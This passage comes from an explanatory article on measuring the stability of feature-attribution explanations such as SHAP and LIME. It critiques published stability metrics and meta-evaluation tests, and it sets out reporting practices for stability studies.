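Hwang and colleagues also show how a tester could remove the turnover without improving the explanation. Replacing the background data with a few cluster centres made SHAP much more consistent between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations differed from the full-background explanation by more than the top-3 threshold. For a decision tree, the share was 89% with cluster centres and 6% with random backgrounds. Using cluster centres changes what SHAP compares each prediction against, so the explanations are consistent with each other but describe a slightly different comparison.

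### How closely the scores agree

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) compared a standard sensitivity score with a rank-based one. They explained 100 inputs from each of three credit datasets with LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which explains predictions with rules. The Spearman correlations between the two scores were −0.70, −0.86 and −0.60. They are negative because a low sensitivity score and a high rank-based score both mean a stable explanation.

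Even with those correlations, the two scores can often disagree about which of two explanations is more stable. If both scores followed bell curves, they would disagree in 16% of cases at a correlation of −0.86 and in 29% at −0.60.

Agreement about individual explanations could be much weaker still, because the correlations pool all three methods. If both scores put every SHAP explanation ahead of every LIME explanation, and every LIME explanation ahead of every Anchor explanation, but were unrelated within each method, the correlation would still be about −0.89. Such an ordering is plausible because in the paper's later comparisons on the same datasets, SHAP always came first for rank-based stability and Anchor almost always came last. The two scores may therefore agree mainly on which method is more stable.

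The rank-based score adds noise to the data used to fit the explainer and leaves the explained input unchanged. Its result for SHAP or LIME depends on how each method uses that data, which a test with perturbed inputs doesn't measure.

Gevaert and colleagues studied a wider set of 13 scores, most of them measures of faithfulness, on eight image datasets. They found that different scores seem to measure different properties of a map, and that results on one dataset don't necessarily carry over to another. They therefore recommend benchmarking methods for each use case instead of relying on a general ranking.

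### Testing the scores themselves

If two scores disagree, one way to choose between them is to test each on explanations whose stability is already known. *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) applies two such tests to max-sensitivity and average sensitivity.

The "perfect explanation" test uses a decision tree trained on 50,000 synthetic images of simple shapes. Because the tree's decision path is visible, its explanation can list exactly the pixels the tree checked. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected a score of 0, and both metrics gave 0.000.

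The "random output" test replaces the explanation with random numbers from a normal distribution and the prediction with a random number between 0 and 1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expect a score of 1 in this test. Max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010, which would mean that random explanations are almost perfectly stable. They conclude that the two metrics are unreliable.

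The published formulas don't support that conclusion. Neither score has an upper limit of 1. If each explanation is a fresh set of random numbers, two explanations of a 784-pixel image are about 40 apart, or 1.41 apart after scaling to unit length. Even for a single pixel, the expected distance is 1.13. A result near 0.01 means the calculation either included further scaling or didn't draw fresh random numbers for every perturbed input.

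Independent random explanations differ just as much for nearby inputs as for distant ones. Restricting the metrics to nearby inputs therefore can't hide this instability, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say it does.

The decision-tree test is also weaker than it seems. A correct explanation of a tree should change when the input crosses a threshold, so correctness doesn't guarantee a score of 0. The result mainly shows that the perturbations didn't change the explanation. A broken metric that always returned 0 would also pass.

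Hedström and colleagues take a more general approach with MetaQuantus, which measures how well an evaluation score meets the conditions they set out for a good one. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Hedström's group applied it to ten scores, including max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant, but reached no clear conclusion about the stability scores.

Before comparing methods, a tester can run a simpler check of the metric on maps whose stability is known. A constant map should get a distance of 0, and maps drawn at random each time should score at the chance level. Mixing a fixed map with increasing amounts of random noise should raise the score steadily from 0 to the chance level. Passing this check doesn't show that a metric measures what users care about, but the check would have exposed the problem in the random-output test.

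### Choosing settings that favour a method

Combining just three kinds of perturbation, two kinds of scaling, four ways of comparing maps and two ways of summarizing the results gives 48 stability scores. Because so many settings are defensible, a researcher can choose the ones that make a preferred method look good, perhaps without intending to.

In the ImageNet results of Kamath and colleagues, the ranking of attribution methods often depends on the score and the network. Their table compares six methods across six columns. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, each method clearly beats the other in at least one column. Three of these reversals appear on the ordinary network when only the score changes. The other seven appear only when the adversarially trained network is included as well. DeepLIFT, however, beats integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and LRP in every column.

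The simplest protection against selective reporting is to fix the settings before looking at the results, ideally by choosing a perturbation that matches the intended use. Someone who needs to explore first can use a separate set of inputs. Reporting how often one method beats another across all the settings tried is also more informative than reporting only the most favourable setting.

### What to report

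Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. They organize their account of attribution methods around five choices that such studies should state:

- the value function, which defines what the model returns when features are missing;
- the reference, such as a black baseline image;
- the path from the reference to the input;
- the distribution of any perturbations that the method itself uses;
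- the conservation rule, which fixes the quantity that methods like LRP pass back through the network.

Stability studies need to report these details because a different baseline or background sample can change both the attribution map and its measured stability. They also need to describe the stability score itself. The table gives an example of a description that is precise enough.

| What to state | Example |
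| --- | --- |
| Explained output | Logit of the predicted class |
| Perturbed inputs | 50 draws of uniform noise within 0.05 per pixel, with pixels from 0 to 1 |
| Excluded inputs | Any that change the label or move its probability by more than 0.05 |
| Randomness | Same seed for every explanation, with repeated runs reported separately |
| Preparation | Signed scores, summed over colour channels, each map at unit l2 length |
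| Comparison | l2 distance, and top-1000 overlap with ties broken at random |
| Summary | Mean and maximum for each image, then the median over 500 images with a 95% interval |
| Reference values | The same scores for maps of unrelated images |
| Fidelity | Infidelity for 20 × 20 patches set to the image mean, and its value for a map of zeros |
| Software | Library version and any settings changed from the defaults |

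For methods that use random samples, Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs instead of a single explanation. One SHAP run on 9,000 test inputs took them about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days. Five runs on 100 inputs are enough to show whether the top features are consistent, and would take about 80 minutes at the same speed.

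Publishing the maps would also help. Gevaert and colleagues note that max-sensitivity requires access to the attribution method, because the tester must rerun it on every perturbed input. Readers therefore can't calculate it from the heatmaps in a paper. For 500 images of 224 × 224 pixels with 50 perturbed copies each, the full set of maps takes up about 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per pixel. Anyone could then apply a different scaling or comparison score to the maps and see whether the ranking of the methods changes.
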